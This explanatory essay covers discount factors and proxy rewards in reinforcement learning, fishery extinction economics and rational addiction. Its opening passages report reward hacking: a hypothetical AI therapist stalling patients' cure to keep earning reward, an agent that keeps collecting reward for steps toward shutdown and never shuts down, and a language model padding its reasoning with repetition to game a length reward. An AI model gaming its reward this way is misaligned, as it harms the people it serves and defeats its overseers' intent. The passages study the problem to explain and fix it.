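Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example with higher stakes, in which an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer and longer. Its reward model is learned from choices between transcripts of sessions by professional therapists, so it probably rewards short abstentions, which are a step towards a cure. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward. The AI might therefore get the most proxy reward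 by repeatedly asking for one-minute abstentions and never moving on to longer ones.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who noticed this would fix it, but they worry that the therapist would then settle on another intermediate step. They apply the same reasoning to an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the reward model gives reward for steps towards shutting down, the agent can collect more by staying on and repeating them.

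### Trainers who mostly press the reward key

People can also train an agent by rewarding it directly, one keypress at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects of this kind had all used heavier discounting than is usual in reinforcement learning, and suspected that this was because trainers are generous with reward. In logs from two of their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the 46 were training agents that could not clear even ten lines in a game of Tetris.

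If most actions receive positive reward, some loop will probably have a positive total, and an agent with γ near 1 will prefer it to a goal that ends the episode. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They first tested it on mountain car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained agents on 19 reward models, each fitted to one person's keypresses, for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps, at discount factors from 0 to 1. The worst possible result, in which the car never reaches the top, occurred with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 at γ = 0.99.

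At γ = 1, the agents drove well at first and got worse with further training. With every model, they ended up collecting more predicted human reward per episode than agents with γ = 0, so their poor driving was not a failure to learn. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five were going round in loops.

The trainers had given their feedback to agents with γ = 0, though, and might have behaved differently with an agent that looked ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent live, and each agent used one of five discount factors. The agent had to find its way through a 30-cell grid to a goal 19 moves away. It replanned about 40 times per move, so it nearly always followed the best policy for the feedback so far. A session ended when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

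Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance. Two thirds of the trainers gave mostly positive feedback. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, including half of the models from trainers who gave mostly punishment, so it takes a lot of punishment to remove every such loop.

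It also mattered whether the task ended. Suppose a trainer's generosity adds a constant b to the reward at every step. If the episode ends after T steps, the extra return is

b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

which grows with T, so the agent gains by putting off the goal. If the task never ends, the extra return is b/(1−γ) for every policy, and the ranking stays the same. The zero point of a reward model, which comparisons between clips of equal length leave open, is therefore harmless in an endless task but can change the best policy in one that ends.

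In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with one change. An agent that reached the goal went back to the start, and later rewards still counted towards its return. After this change, generous feedback no longer kept agents from reaching the goal. With data from 107 trainers, success was about the same at every γ below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99.

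Making a task endless helps when the reward is too high by the same amount in every state, but it can't correct a reward that is too high only in particular states. The three-state example of Marklund and colleagues never ends, since the terminal goal leads back to the common state. The agent still stays at the instrumental goal, because going round the loop takes 102 steps and the proxy reward for waiting is too high.

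Lowering γ to zero would also remove the loops, but the agent then learns only which action the trainer approves of in each cell. Knox and Stone tested this by blocking the route that successful agents had learned. Of the agents trained at γ = 0.99, 9 out of 19 found another way to the goal, while none of those trained at γ = 0 or 0.7 did.

Agents in larger environments can't replan over every state. When Knox and Stone made the agent concentrate its planning on nearby states, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250, even though the task was endless and γ was 0.99. Their explanation is that every state starts with an estimated value of zero and mostly positive feedback raises the estimates for places the agent has already been, so it keeps returning to them. The failure is in the learning, because the objective itself ranks the goal higher.

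In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal was, and ended the episode when the agent reached either one. With γ = 0.99, the agents that planned almost perfectly were significantly less likely to reach the goal ten times than the agents that planned only over nearby states. Knox and Stone suspect that the agents that planned less far were less likely to find loops that yield positive reward. The groups had only 16 and 14 trainers, but the result is what one would expect if the objective itself favours looping.

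### Paying a language model for length

Researchers have documented language models using repetition to gain reward, though the reward came from a formula and not from people. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning before answering. Longer reasoning often helps on hard problems, so they made the reward depend on length as well as correctness. A correct answer received a higher reward if it was short, while a wrong answer received a smaller penalty if it was long, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it was unlikely to be right.

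With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating text instead of solving them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues had counted as a sign that it was trying a different approach. Like the reward models above, the formula rewarded a means, in this case longer reasoning, as if it were the goal. It ranks a correct answer first, a long wrong answer second and a short wrong answer last. When the model can't solve a question, its best policy is therefore to pad its answer, up to the length limit, where a separate penalty applies. Yeo and colleagues saw more repetition when accuracy was low, which fits this ranking.

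In response, they added a penalty for repeated phrases and applied it to the repeated words. A model trained with the penalty wrote shorter reasoning and did better on the tests than one trained without it, but they compared only one training run of each kind.

Yeo and colleagues changed the training algorithm to give each kind of reward its own discount factor (γ), and found that the penalty worked best with a lower γ than the reward for the answer. With γ = 1, a penalty for a repeated phrase counts equally against everything the model wrote before it, including thousands of words of sound reasoning. With γ = 0.9, text 100 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier receives less than a thirty-thousandth of the penalty, so the model gets a clear signal about which words to avoid.

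The reward for a correct answer needed a higher γ. When Yeo and colleagues lowered it too far, the model switched approaches more often, quickly abandoning any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer, and its test results got worse. They suggest that only the text just before the answer received noticeable reward, so the model undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible.

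## How does discounting make a delayed harm look small?

An agent may choose harmful actions even when its reward function counts every harm in full and it predicts those harms perfectly, because discounting gives less weight to harms that come later. This differs from the boat, bicycle and ladder climber examples, in which the agent was rewarded for the wrong thing.

Suppose an act brings a benefit b at once and a harm h after d steps. It adds b − γᵈh to the discounted return. If each act causes its own separate harm, an agent that repeats the act at every step gets

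(b − γᵈh) / (1 − γ)

Both expressions are positive exactly when b > γᵈh, so an act that is worth doing once is worth doing forever. (Harm that builds up within a person, where one dose changes the effect of the next, needs a different model.) The largest harm that the agent accepts, as a multiple of the benefit, is 1/γᵈ:

| γ | Harm 10 steps later | 100 steps later | 500 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
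| 0.9 | 2.9 | about 38,000 | about 8 × 10²² |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 152 |
| 0.999 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

If an act brings an immediate benefit of 1 and a harm of 100 that arrives 500 steps later, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 reduces the harm to 0.66 at the time of the act. Each act is then worth 0.34, and repeating it at every step forever is worth about 34, compared with 0 for never acting. The agent that repeats the act receives a reward of 1 per step for the first 500 steps and −99 per step from then on.

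The agent continues even after the harms start to arrive, because those harms come from acts it can no longer undo, and the harm from today's act is still 500 steps away. If it stopped now, it would give up 1 point per step for 500 steps before anything improved.

At γ = 0.999, the agent would refuse this bargain, but it would accept the same harm if the delay were about 4,600 steps. For any γ below 1, the agent would accept any finite harm if the delay were long enough. This can be sensible if γ is the chance of surviving each step, but under the other interpretations of γ, the harm always occurs.

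### Paying to put off an exit

An agent can also lose a little over and over again to postpone a single larger loss. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two ordinary states and an end state:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wait | −1 | First |
| First | Go on | −1 | Second |
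| Second | Go back | γ | First |
| Second | Leave | −1 | End |

From the first state, the quickest way out costs 2 points in total. An agent that shuttles between the two states loses 1 − γ on every lap, so its total return falls without limit, and no policy has a worse one. With discounting, a lap that starts in the first state is worth −1 + γ², and endless laps are worth

(−1 + γ²) / (1 − γ²) = −1

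Leaving is worth −1 − γ, which is lower. The discounted objective therefore ranks endless shuttling first, and Yin and colleagues stress that this holds however close γ is to 1. (Their introduction names the wrong policy as the discounted optimum, but their table of returns has the right one.)

The algebra is correct, but the reward for going back is itself set equal to γ. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore also changes the environment, cutting the loss per lap from 0.05 to 0.01. A designer who adjusts the discount factor of a real agent leaves the environment alone. To see what that does, fix the reward for going back at 0.9:

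| γ | Shuttling forever | Leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.00 | −1.90 | Shuttling |
| 0.95 | −1.49 | −1.95 | Shuttling |
| 0.99 | −5.48 | −1.99 | Leaving |

The switch comes from comparing one more lap with none. An agent in the second state can leave now and lose 1. Or it can go back for 0.9, pay 1 at the next step to return, and leave one step later. The extra lap is better if

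0.9 − γ − γ² > −1

which holds when γ is below about 0.966. At γ = 0.95, postponing the exit by two steps saves 0.0975 and the lap costs 0.05. The agent is then back where it was, facing the same comparison, so it does another lap. After a hundred laps it has lost 10 points to put off losing 1.

So the example supports a weaker claim than Yin and colleagues make. It shows that for every γ below 1 there is some environment in which the best discounted policy has the worst total return, but not that any one environment has this property at every γ. Blackwell proved that in a finite MDP with fixed rewards, the best discounted policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The threshold depends on the size of the loss. In this example, if the agent loses a small amount ε per lap, the best policy switches at a γ of about 1 − ε/3, so avoiding a loss of a thousandth per lap requires a γ above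 0.9996. A designer who doesn't know the smallest such loss in the environment can't be sure that any particular γ is safe.

Yin and colleagues also prove a general upper bound on how much total return an agent can lose by maximising the discounted return instead. One term of the bound is proportional to (1 − γ) times the length of the longest possible episode. If the agent can loop forever, that length is infinite, and so is the bound. But an infinite upper bound doesn't prove that there is any loss, so the theorem adds little to the example.

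Yin and colleagues first propose giving the end state a value of its own. If that value is 2/γ, leaving the second state is worth −1 + γ(2/γ) = 1, so the agent leaves at every γ. This amounts to a reward for finishing, and the designer has to know beforehand that finishing is right. Yin and colleagues lower the end value instead when all rewards are positive and carrying on gives the highest total return.

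In a deterministic task where every step brings a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, never finishing is worth −100. If the end state is worth more than −100, the agent takes the shortest route to it, and if it is worth less, the agent stays away forever. An agent facing a final loss of 150 therefore loses 1 at every step, forever, to avoid losing 150 once, like a borrower who would rather pay interest forever than repay the loan. It does so because each step of delay reduces the discounted final loss by 1%, or 1.5, which is more than the 1 lost on that step.

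### A fish stock as an investment

Economists encountered this problem in fisheries and whaling. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, credits the mathematician Colin Clark with the first model of species extinction, and Clark's *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) became the framework for most later work. The case of a sole owner is striking because the owner has the whole future catch to lose, whereas a fisherman who competes with others has little reason to spare a fish that somebody else will catch.

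Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, set out the problem. Let x be the size of the stock and F(x) its natural growth per year. The owner chooses how much to catch each year so as to maximise discounted profit, with a discount rate δ. (A rate of 5 per cent a year corresponds to γ of about 0.95 and an effective horizon of about 20 years.)

Assume for the moment that catching costs nothing. One more animal caught today brings in the price p. It also changes next year's growth, and every later year's, by F′(x), the slope of the growth curve. If the owner then holds the stock at its new level, the catch falls by F′(x) animals a year forever, a loss worth pF′(x)/δ today. It therefore pays to go on catching as long as F′(x) is below δ, and the best stock satisfies

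F′(x) = δ

An animal left in the sea is an investment whose return is the growth it adds. The owner leaves it there only if that return at least matches the interest rate.

A common assumption is logistic growth, F(x) = rx(1 − x/K). A small stock grows at the rate r, growth slows as the stock gets larger, and it stops at K. The slope is r(1 − 2x/K), and setting it equal to δ gives

Best stock = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

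or zero if δ is at least r. Take a slow-growing animal with r = 5 per cent a year and K = 400,000. Without discounting, the owner would keep 200,000 animals, the number at which growth is fastest, and catch 5,000 a year. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the best stock is 120,000, with a catch of 4,200 a year. At 5 per cent it is zero.

We can check the last result with a price of 1 per animal and the full starting population of 400,000. An owner who takes everything at once gets 400,000. An owner who takes half at once and then 5,000 a year forever gets a present value of 200,000 + 5,000/0.05 = 300,000. The second owner has caught as many animals as the first after 40 years, and 700,000 after a century, but at a discount rate of 5 per cent all the later catches together add only 100,000 to the present value. The radio script *Economics of Environment*, from the University of Houston, applies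 the same arithmetic to the blue whale and concludes that a company that had killed every one in 1960 would now earn more in interest on the profit than it could by whaling.

Clark and colleagues show that the owner's best policy is to fish at full capacity whenever the stock is above its best level and not at all when it is below. If the best level is zero, the owner repeats the same action every year, fishing at full capacity however few animals remain.

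### The cost of the last catch

Free harvesting is a poor description of most fishing, because scarce fish are harder to find. In the model of Clark and colleagues, the catch is qEx, where E is fishing effort (the number of boats at work, say) and q measures how easily they catch the fish. If a unit of effort costs c, each fish costs

c(x) = c/(qx)

Halving the stock doubles the cost of catching a fish, and this cost rises without limit as the stock approaches zero. If a fish sells for p, it costs more to catch than it sells for when the stock is below c/(pq).

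A larger stock is now worth something besides its growth, since it makes every catch cheaper. The rule for the best stock becomes

F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ

The cost falls as the stock rises, so c′(x) is negative and the second term adds to the return on leaving fish in the sea. Suppose fishing breaks even at a stock of 40,000, a tenth of K, and leave the other numbers as they were:

| Discount rate | Best stock if catching is free | Best stock with these costs |
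|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 220,000 |
| 2% | 120,000 | 160,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 0 | about 65,000 |

As the discount rate rises further, the best stock approaches 40,000 but never falls below it, so an owner with these costs greatly reduces the stock but never exterminates it. The economist Vernon Smith had found that the best plan ends in extinction if a species grows slowly enough. Sinn (1982) replied that even a species with very low growth should survive once the catch depends on the size of the stock. He added that Clark and Munro, who had reached a result like Smith's, had stressed that extinction is optimal only under several further conditions.

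The profit calculation gives two such conditions. Starting from an unfished stock, the owner can quickly reduce it to some level x and hold it there, or clear the remaining x animals as well. Clearing them is better if it yields more than the discounted profit from catching their growth forever, which is (p − c(x))F(x)/δ. Extinction is the best plan only if clearing is better at every x.

The first condition is that the last animal must sell for more than it costs to catch, or p > c(0). This can't hold if the cost is c/(qx), which grows without limit as animals become rare, so the cost must level off instead. Schooling fish come closer to this, because a boat that finds a school can fill its nets even when few schools are left.

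The second condition is that the discount rate must be high enough relative to the stock's growth. It must be at least r, the growth rate of a small stock, because otherwise the remaining animals multiply faster than money in the bank. A rate just above r may not be enough, because animals get harder to find as the owner clears the stock, so each one earns less profit. If the cost per animal rises at a steady or increasing rate as the stock shrinks, the average profit per animal cleared is still at least half the profit on the first, so a discount rate above 2r is always enough.

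Suppose the price is 1 and the cost of catching an animal rises linearly from zero at full stock to 0.9 for the last animal. With r = 5 per cent, extinction becomes the best plan only once the discount rate reaches just under 6 per cent. At 5.5 per cent, the owner does best to keep about 83,000 animals, even though the last animal would sell at a profit and money grows faster than the herd.

### Prices and boats

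The calculation so far also holds the price constant. If the price rises by g per cent a year, an animal left in the sea grows more valuable as well as reproducing, and if harvesting costs nothing, the owner acts as if the discount rate were δ − g. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a price that rises by 3 per cent a year raises the best stock from zero to 120,000. A price that rises because the animal is getting scarce can have the opposite effect. The break-even stock is c/(pq), so if the price doubles, hunting stays profitable down to half the previous break-even stock.

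Large catches can also lower the price. The radio script's arithmetic leaves out the fact that nobody could have sold every blue whale in a single year at the usual price. Cropper and colleagues (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied owners whose benefit is not simply proportional to the catch. They found that when the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small. The same discount rate may therefore make it optimal for an owner to wipe out a depleted stock but preserve a large one.

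Once the cost of boats is included, a higher discount rate can either raise or lower the best stock for the owner. Money tied up in a boat could earn interest elsewhere, so Clark and colleagues include in the cost of effort a rent of (δ + depreciation) times the boat's price. A higher discount rate therefore makes fishing more expensive, which protects the stock, but it also makes future catches less valuable. In an extreme case, boats never wear out, can be resold at cost and are the only expense. If their price is such that fishing breaks even at a stock of 40,000 when δ is 5 per cent, the best stock is about 137,000 at a discount rate of 2 per cent, 100,000 at 5 per cent and 116,000 at 10 per cent.

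If the owner cannot resell the boats, only running costs matter once they are bought, so it pays to fish the stock down to a lower level than if the boats could be sold. In the version where boats never wear out, Clark and colleagues find that the owner of an unfished stock may rationally buy a large fleet, fish down to this lower level, and then have more boats than the sustainable catch requires. They call such a fishery overcapitalised only in hindsight, because the owner planned for the surplus from the start.

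### Where nobody owns the fish

Fishermen who share a stock without any limits behave as if they had an infinite discount rate. Clark (2013) explains why in *Mathematics and Resource Management*, using a theory that the economist H. Scott Gordon published in 1954. Boats keep arriving as long as fishing makes a profit, so the stock falls to the break-even level c/(pq), which is 40,000 in the example. An owner approaches that level only as the discount rate grows without limit. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, a review of Clark's work, likewise says that a rate of zero gives the largest sustainable profit and an infinite rate gives the open fishery. The review adds that a private owner with a high enough discount rate could exterminate the stock, which is a problem for economists who recommend private ownership as the cure for overfishing.

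It is hard to blame an actual extinction on discounting, because a lack of property rights can have the same effect. Smith (1975), in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, attributes the loss of the mammoth and other large herding animals to easy hunting, valuable carcasses, slow growth and the fact that nobody owned the herds. The first three also make extinction optimal for an impatient owner. But hunters without property rights would have had little reason to spare the animals even if they had cared about the distant future as much as the present. Taylor and Weder (2023) model extinction within the whole economy, where every species is naturally vulnerable to some degree and human activity magnifies the danger.

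In some real fisheries, costs matter more than discounting. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn examined two tuna populations in the western and central Pacific and two Australian stocks, the northern tiger prawn and the orange roughy. According to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), larger stocks and higher profits went together in all four, so a profit-seeking owner would want more fish in the sea. The model predicts this for moderate discount rates and costs that rise as fish become scarce. Four stocks are too few to show how common this is, and depletion could still be more profitable for species that grow slowly and stay cheap to catch.

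Even where a large stock is the most profitable, rebuilding it means giving up income for a long time. Suppose an open fishery has reduced the stock in the example to 40,000, and an owner with a discount rate of 2 per cent takes over. The best plan is to close the fishery until the stock reaches 160,000, which takes about 36 years. At 5 per cent, the target is 100,000 and the closure lasts 22 years. Clark and colleagues call such a shutdown drastic, and say that where politics prevents it, the owner should fish as little as possible until the stock recovers. Clark and Munro (2017), in *Capital Theory and the Economics of Fisheries*, argue that this kind of analysis now has immediate policy relevance, and call for further work on the economics of such large investments in fish stocks.

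### The value of a living stock

All these calculations value an animal only at its sale price when dead. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, add a penalty for the benefits people lose if a species goes extinct, and assume the manager is unsure what conditions would cause extinction. The best policy then becomes more cautious.

In the example with free harvesting and a discount rate of 5 per cent, a small penalty is enough to stop the owner from killing every animal. An owner who keeps x animals instead of none gives up discounted profit equal to the price of only x²/K animals, because a small herd grows at almost the discount rate. Keeping 20,000 costs the price of 1,000 animals, a quarter of one per cent of what the owner would earn by killing all 400,000. A yearly payment worth 50 animals, for as long as the species survives, would make up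 for that loss. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, keeping 20,000 costs the price of 10,500 animals, and the payment would have to be worth 1,050 animals a year. Somebody has to make the payment, or a regulator has to charge the owner for the loss of the species. Otherwise the value of the living animals, like the harm from the pump's fumes, doesn't enter the owner's calculation.

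## Can a self-destructive habit be the best plan?

When people smoke, drink or take heroin, the effects of past use accumulate, making life worse and the next dose harder to refuse. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that someone who foresees all this may still do best, by their own stable preferences, to become an addict and remain one. They also claimed that real addictions are usually rational in this sense. Whether such a plan can exist is a mathematical question with a short answer, but economists have disagreed for decades about the empirical question of whether real addicts follow one.

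### A habit with two states

An MDP with two states is enough for the mathematical question:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Abstain | 10 | Healthy |
| Healthy | Use | 12 | Dependent |
| Dependent | Use | 6 | Dependent |
| Dependent | Quit | 0 | Healthy |

A healthy agent that starts using gains 2 points at once and then loses 4 at every later step, because it gets 6 instead of 10. That stream of losses is worth 4γ/(1−γ) today. A dependent agent faces the opposite trade: quitting costs it 6 points now and gains it 4 at every later step. So the agent

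starts if 4γ/(1−γ) < 2, which means γ < 1/3

quits if 4γ/(1−γ) > 6, which means γ > 0.6

Alternating between using and quitting is never better than both steady plans. The values at three discount factors are:

| γ | Healthy, abstain forever | Healthy, start and never stop | Dependent, never stop | Dependent, quit and then act optimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
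| 0.9 | 100 | 66 | 60 | 90 |

At γ = 0.2, the agent starts the habit and never stops. Over the first hundred steps it collects 606 points, compared with 1,000 for an agent that abstains. It has perfect foresight and makes no calculation errors, so the habit is the best plan under the discounted objective.

At γ = 0.5 the best action depends on the agent's past. A healthy agent abstains forever and a dependent one uses forever, although both have the same rewards and discount factor. A brief disturbance can therefore have permanent effects. Suppose stress raises the healthy agent's reward for using from 12 to more than 14 for one step. The agent then does best to use, and to keep using after the stress has passed. At γ = 0.9 a stronger stress that raised the reward above 19 would also make the agent use, but it would quit at the next step.

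Becker and Murphy describe the same pattern in people. Peer pressure in adolescence, or a tour of duty in Vietnam, may temporarily raise someone's consumption and leave behind a habit that would never have formed otherwise. They acknowledge that most veterans who took drugs in Vietnam gave them up after returning home.

Some critics objected that the theory portrays addicts as happy, when real ones are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using. The dependent agent at γ = 0.5 fits this description. Its value is 12, compared with 20 for a healthy agent, but forcing it to quit lowers that value to 10. Without discounting, the agent forced to quit has earned more by the third step, with 20 points against 18 for one that keeps using.

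The thresholds look low, and they are extreme if quitting takes a month, since an agent with γ = 0.6 then gives a reward a year away a weight of only 0.002. A more patient agent stays dependent only if quitting hurts more, because the pain must exceed the later gain per step multiplied by γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 a month, the pain would have to outweigh 99 months of better health. This trade-off does not easily explain why a fairly patient smoker avoids a few bad weeks, unless the cravings last much longer than that or the smoker expects to relapse.

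### The stock of past consumption

In Becker and Murphy's own model, time is continuous and a person chooses how much to consume at each moment. Past consumption adds up to a stock S, which changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − fS

where c is current consumption and f is the rate at which the effects of earlier use fade. (Becker and Murphy use other letters.) The person maximises discounted utility, which depends on c, on S and on spending on everything else. With a harmful good, a larger stock lowers utility and may lower earnings too. Each unit therefore costs more than its price in the shop, and Becker and Murphy call the shop price plus the value of the future harm its full price.

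They define a good as potentially addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. A bigger stock must make another unit more attractive, but this isn't sufficient, because it may also make the future harm worse. If utility is quadratic and the discount rate δ equals the interest rate, the exact condition is

(δ + 2f)a > b

Here a is how much an extra unit of stock raises the benefit of consuming a little more, and b is how quickly the harm from extra stock grows as the stock builds up. Economists call this condition adjacent complementarity. In the two-state example, dependence halves the reward for using, from 12 to 6, but triples what the agent gains by using instead of not using, from 2 to 6. The lower reward corresponds to what addiction researchers call tolerance, and the larger gain to what they call reinforcement.

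A higher δ makes the condition easier to meet, since a person who discounts heavily gives little weight to the growing future harm. But even someone who does not discount at all (δ = 0) can form a habit if the effects of past use fade quickly enough. Becker and Murphy also point out that a person with few years left has reason to behave like a heavy discounter, much like an agent that may not survive to the next step.

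Whether a habit can run away depends on its steady states, where consumption exactly replaces what fades, so that c = fS. A steady state is unstable if a person with slightly more stock consumes enough to build it up further, while a person with slightly less lets it run down to nothing. This happens when

(δ + 2f)a > b + f(δ + f)k

where k is how quickly the benefit of another unit falls as current consumption rises. Take f = 0.2 a year, a = 0.25, b = 0.064 and k = 1. Adjacent complementarity then holds at every discount rate, but the steady state is unstable only if δ is above 8 per cent. At 5 per cent, the effect of a small disturbance on the stock shrinks by about 2 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, it grows by about 1 per cent a year.

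If a² is less than bk, which makes utility concave, the equations also imply that a steady state cannot be unstable at a discount rate of zero. In this version of the model, a person who does not discount can therefore have a habit, but a small increase in it will not escalate.

Becker and Murphy use unstable steady states to explain why few people smoke a little. When a stable steady state lies above an unstable one, people below the unstable one drift towards abstinence and people above it drift towards heavy use. When past use has an even stronger effect, so that a² exceeds bk, the best level of consumption jumps at a critical stock of past use. An addict whose stock falls just below that point does best to stop abruptly. This account explains quitting "cold turkey" as accepting a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain, without assuming a struggle with a weak will.

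Even a cycle of bingeing and dieting can be an optimal plan. Becker and Murphy assume two stocks, an appetite that eating strengthens and a body weight that makes eating less attractive. If the appetite fades faster than the weight, the person eats more and more until the weight discourages eating enough that they cut back. They then eat less until both stocks are low, and the cycle begins again.

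### Do smokers respond to future prices?

Becker and Murphy cite the fall in smoking after the US Surgeon General's first report on its dangers in 1964 as evidence that smokers care about distant harm. According to a study they quote, the report and similar information had reduced cigarette consumption per head by 34 per cent by 1975. This counts against the view that smokers ignore the future altogether, but people can respond to bad news about their health without having a consistent plan for the rest of their lives.

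Prices allow a more specific test of whether smokers plan ahead. If they do, an expected price rise next year should reduce smoking this year, because a habit that is about to become more expensive is worth less now. The two-state agent behaves this way at γ = 0.3. When healthy, it normally starts using, but if it learns that each use will earn one point less from the next step on, it abstains today, before the penalty applies. The future penalty does not change what an agent with γ = 0 does today.

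In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) looked for this effect in annual data for the US states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated how consumption in one year depends on the current price and on consumption in the years before and after. Because smokers choose how much to smoke in all three years, the researchers used past and future prices and taxes to isolate the changes in consumption that prices had caused. As the theory predicts, lower past and future prices went with more smoking now. A lasting price change also had almost twice as much effect in the long run as in the short run, but this is weak evidence of foresight, since people who form habits without thinking ahead also adjust slowly.

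Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 1997 and at first got a similar result. Next year's consumption had about a third as much influence on current consumption as last year's did. Some economists treat this ratio as an estimate of the discount factor, which would put γ at about 1/3 a year and give almost no weight to a harm ten years away. Gruber and Koszegi warn that the ratio estimates the discount factor only if price changes are temporary or the effects of smoking fade completely within one period.

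Gruber and Koszegi also doubted that smokers could have known the future prices. Of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures had passed only 8 at least a year before they took effect. Slow trends could produce the same pattern, for example if states raised taxes more where smoking was already falling faster. When Gruber and Koszegi allowed each state its own trend, the estimated effect of future prices became smaller than its margin of error, and the effect of future taxes changed sign.

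So Gruber and Koszegi designed a better test, using the months between when a tax increase passed and when it took effect. Sales figures were useless for this because people hoard cigarettes before the tax rises. In California, sales rose from 6.7 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.7 in December, just before a large tax increase, and then fell to about 6. Gruber and Koszegi instead used birth certificates from 1989 to 1996, which record whether the mother smoked and how much. This gave them over 5,000 women in a typical state and month.

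The women smoked less after a tax increase became law but before it took effect. The result held when Gruber and Koszegi allowed for separate state trends, though the effect was about a fifth smaller. New mothers aren't typical smokers, and some may have under-reported their smoking, but this is much stronger evidence of foresight than the annual data.

### Milk, eggs and oranges

A more basic weakness of the annual method is that it can classify goods as addictive when hardly anyone considers them so. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to Canadian national data. Milk, eggs and oranges all came out as rationally addictive, and milk more so than cigarettes.

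A little algebra shows how such a result can arise. Suppose consumption merely drifts, so that each year's figure is ρ times last year's plus a random disturbance, measured from the average. Nobody in this world looks ahead. Yet the best linear estimate of one year's consumption from the years on either side is

ρ/(1 + ρ²) × (last year's consumption + next year's consumption)

With ρ = 0.9, both years get a weight of about 0.5. This year's consumption influences next year's, but the influence seems to run the other way.

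Economists use past and future prices to avoid this mistake, but the method is unreliable. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that false signs of addiction are likely when consumption changes slowly from year to year, or when even a small part of the variation in prices is a response to consumption. They concluded that economists will often be unable to use this kind of data to distinguish rational addiction from ordinary persistence.

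Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, blame the equation and not the theory. The usual equation states a condition that the best plan must meet, but other, explosive paths meet it too. They replaced it with an equation for the best plan itself, which explains this year's consumption by last year's consumption and by current and future prices. In simulations their equation rarely mistook persistence for foresight. They then applied it to the same Canadian data:

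| Good | Estimated effect of next year's price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only the cigarette estimate is statistically significant, and Dragone and Raggi conclude that only cigarettes are rationally addictive. But the estimated effect for milk is twice as large, and it isn't significant only because it is so imprecise. They also accept that a positive effect could reflect foresight, since people may stock up before a price rise. Their results are good evidence about cigarettes, but leave it fairly unclear whether milk is rationally addictive.

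### Smokers who would rather quit

Even a perfect test of foresight would not rule out time-inconsistent preferences. Gruber and Koszegi built these into the Becker–Murphy model, so that a smoker may plan to quit next month but prefer to put it off again when next month comes. Such smokers also look ahead, and they smoke less when they expect a higher price. Gruber and Koszegi could not distinguish them from time-consistent smokers with their data, and Dragone and Raggi agree that consumption data of this sort provide no sharp test between the two.

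Self-imposed penalties are more informative. Some smokers bet with friends that they will quit, and in one experiment smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. A consistent planner has no use for such a penalty, because one who prefers not to smoke doesn't need it and one who prefers to smoke is only made worse off by it. A consistent planner would welcome a clinic or a patch, though, because it makes quitting less painful. In the two-state example at γ = 0.5, raising the reward for quitting from 0 to just over 2 makes the dependent agent quit.

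Smokers' failed plans to quit support the same conclusion. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent expected not to be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Gruber and Koszegi also report that more than half of serious attempts to quit fail within a week. Becker and Murphy had argued that a rational addict may try several methods before finding one that makes quitting bearable, and that "I want to quit but can't" may mean only that the benefits of quitting do not yet outweigh the drawbacks. Gruber and Koszegi grant that learning and uncertainty could explain repeated failures, but find it implausible that smokers learn so slowly.

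The two theories imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers are consistent planners, a tax should reflect only the harm they do to other people, because they have already accounted for the harm to themselves. If they are inconsistent, a tax can also protect them from their own later choices. Gruber and Koszegi estimate that even modest inconsistency would raise the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

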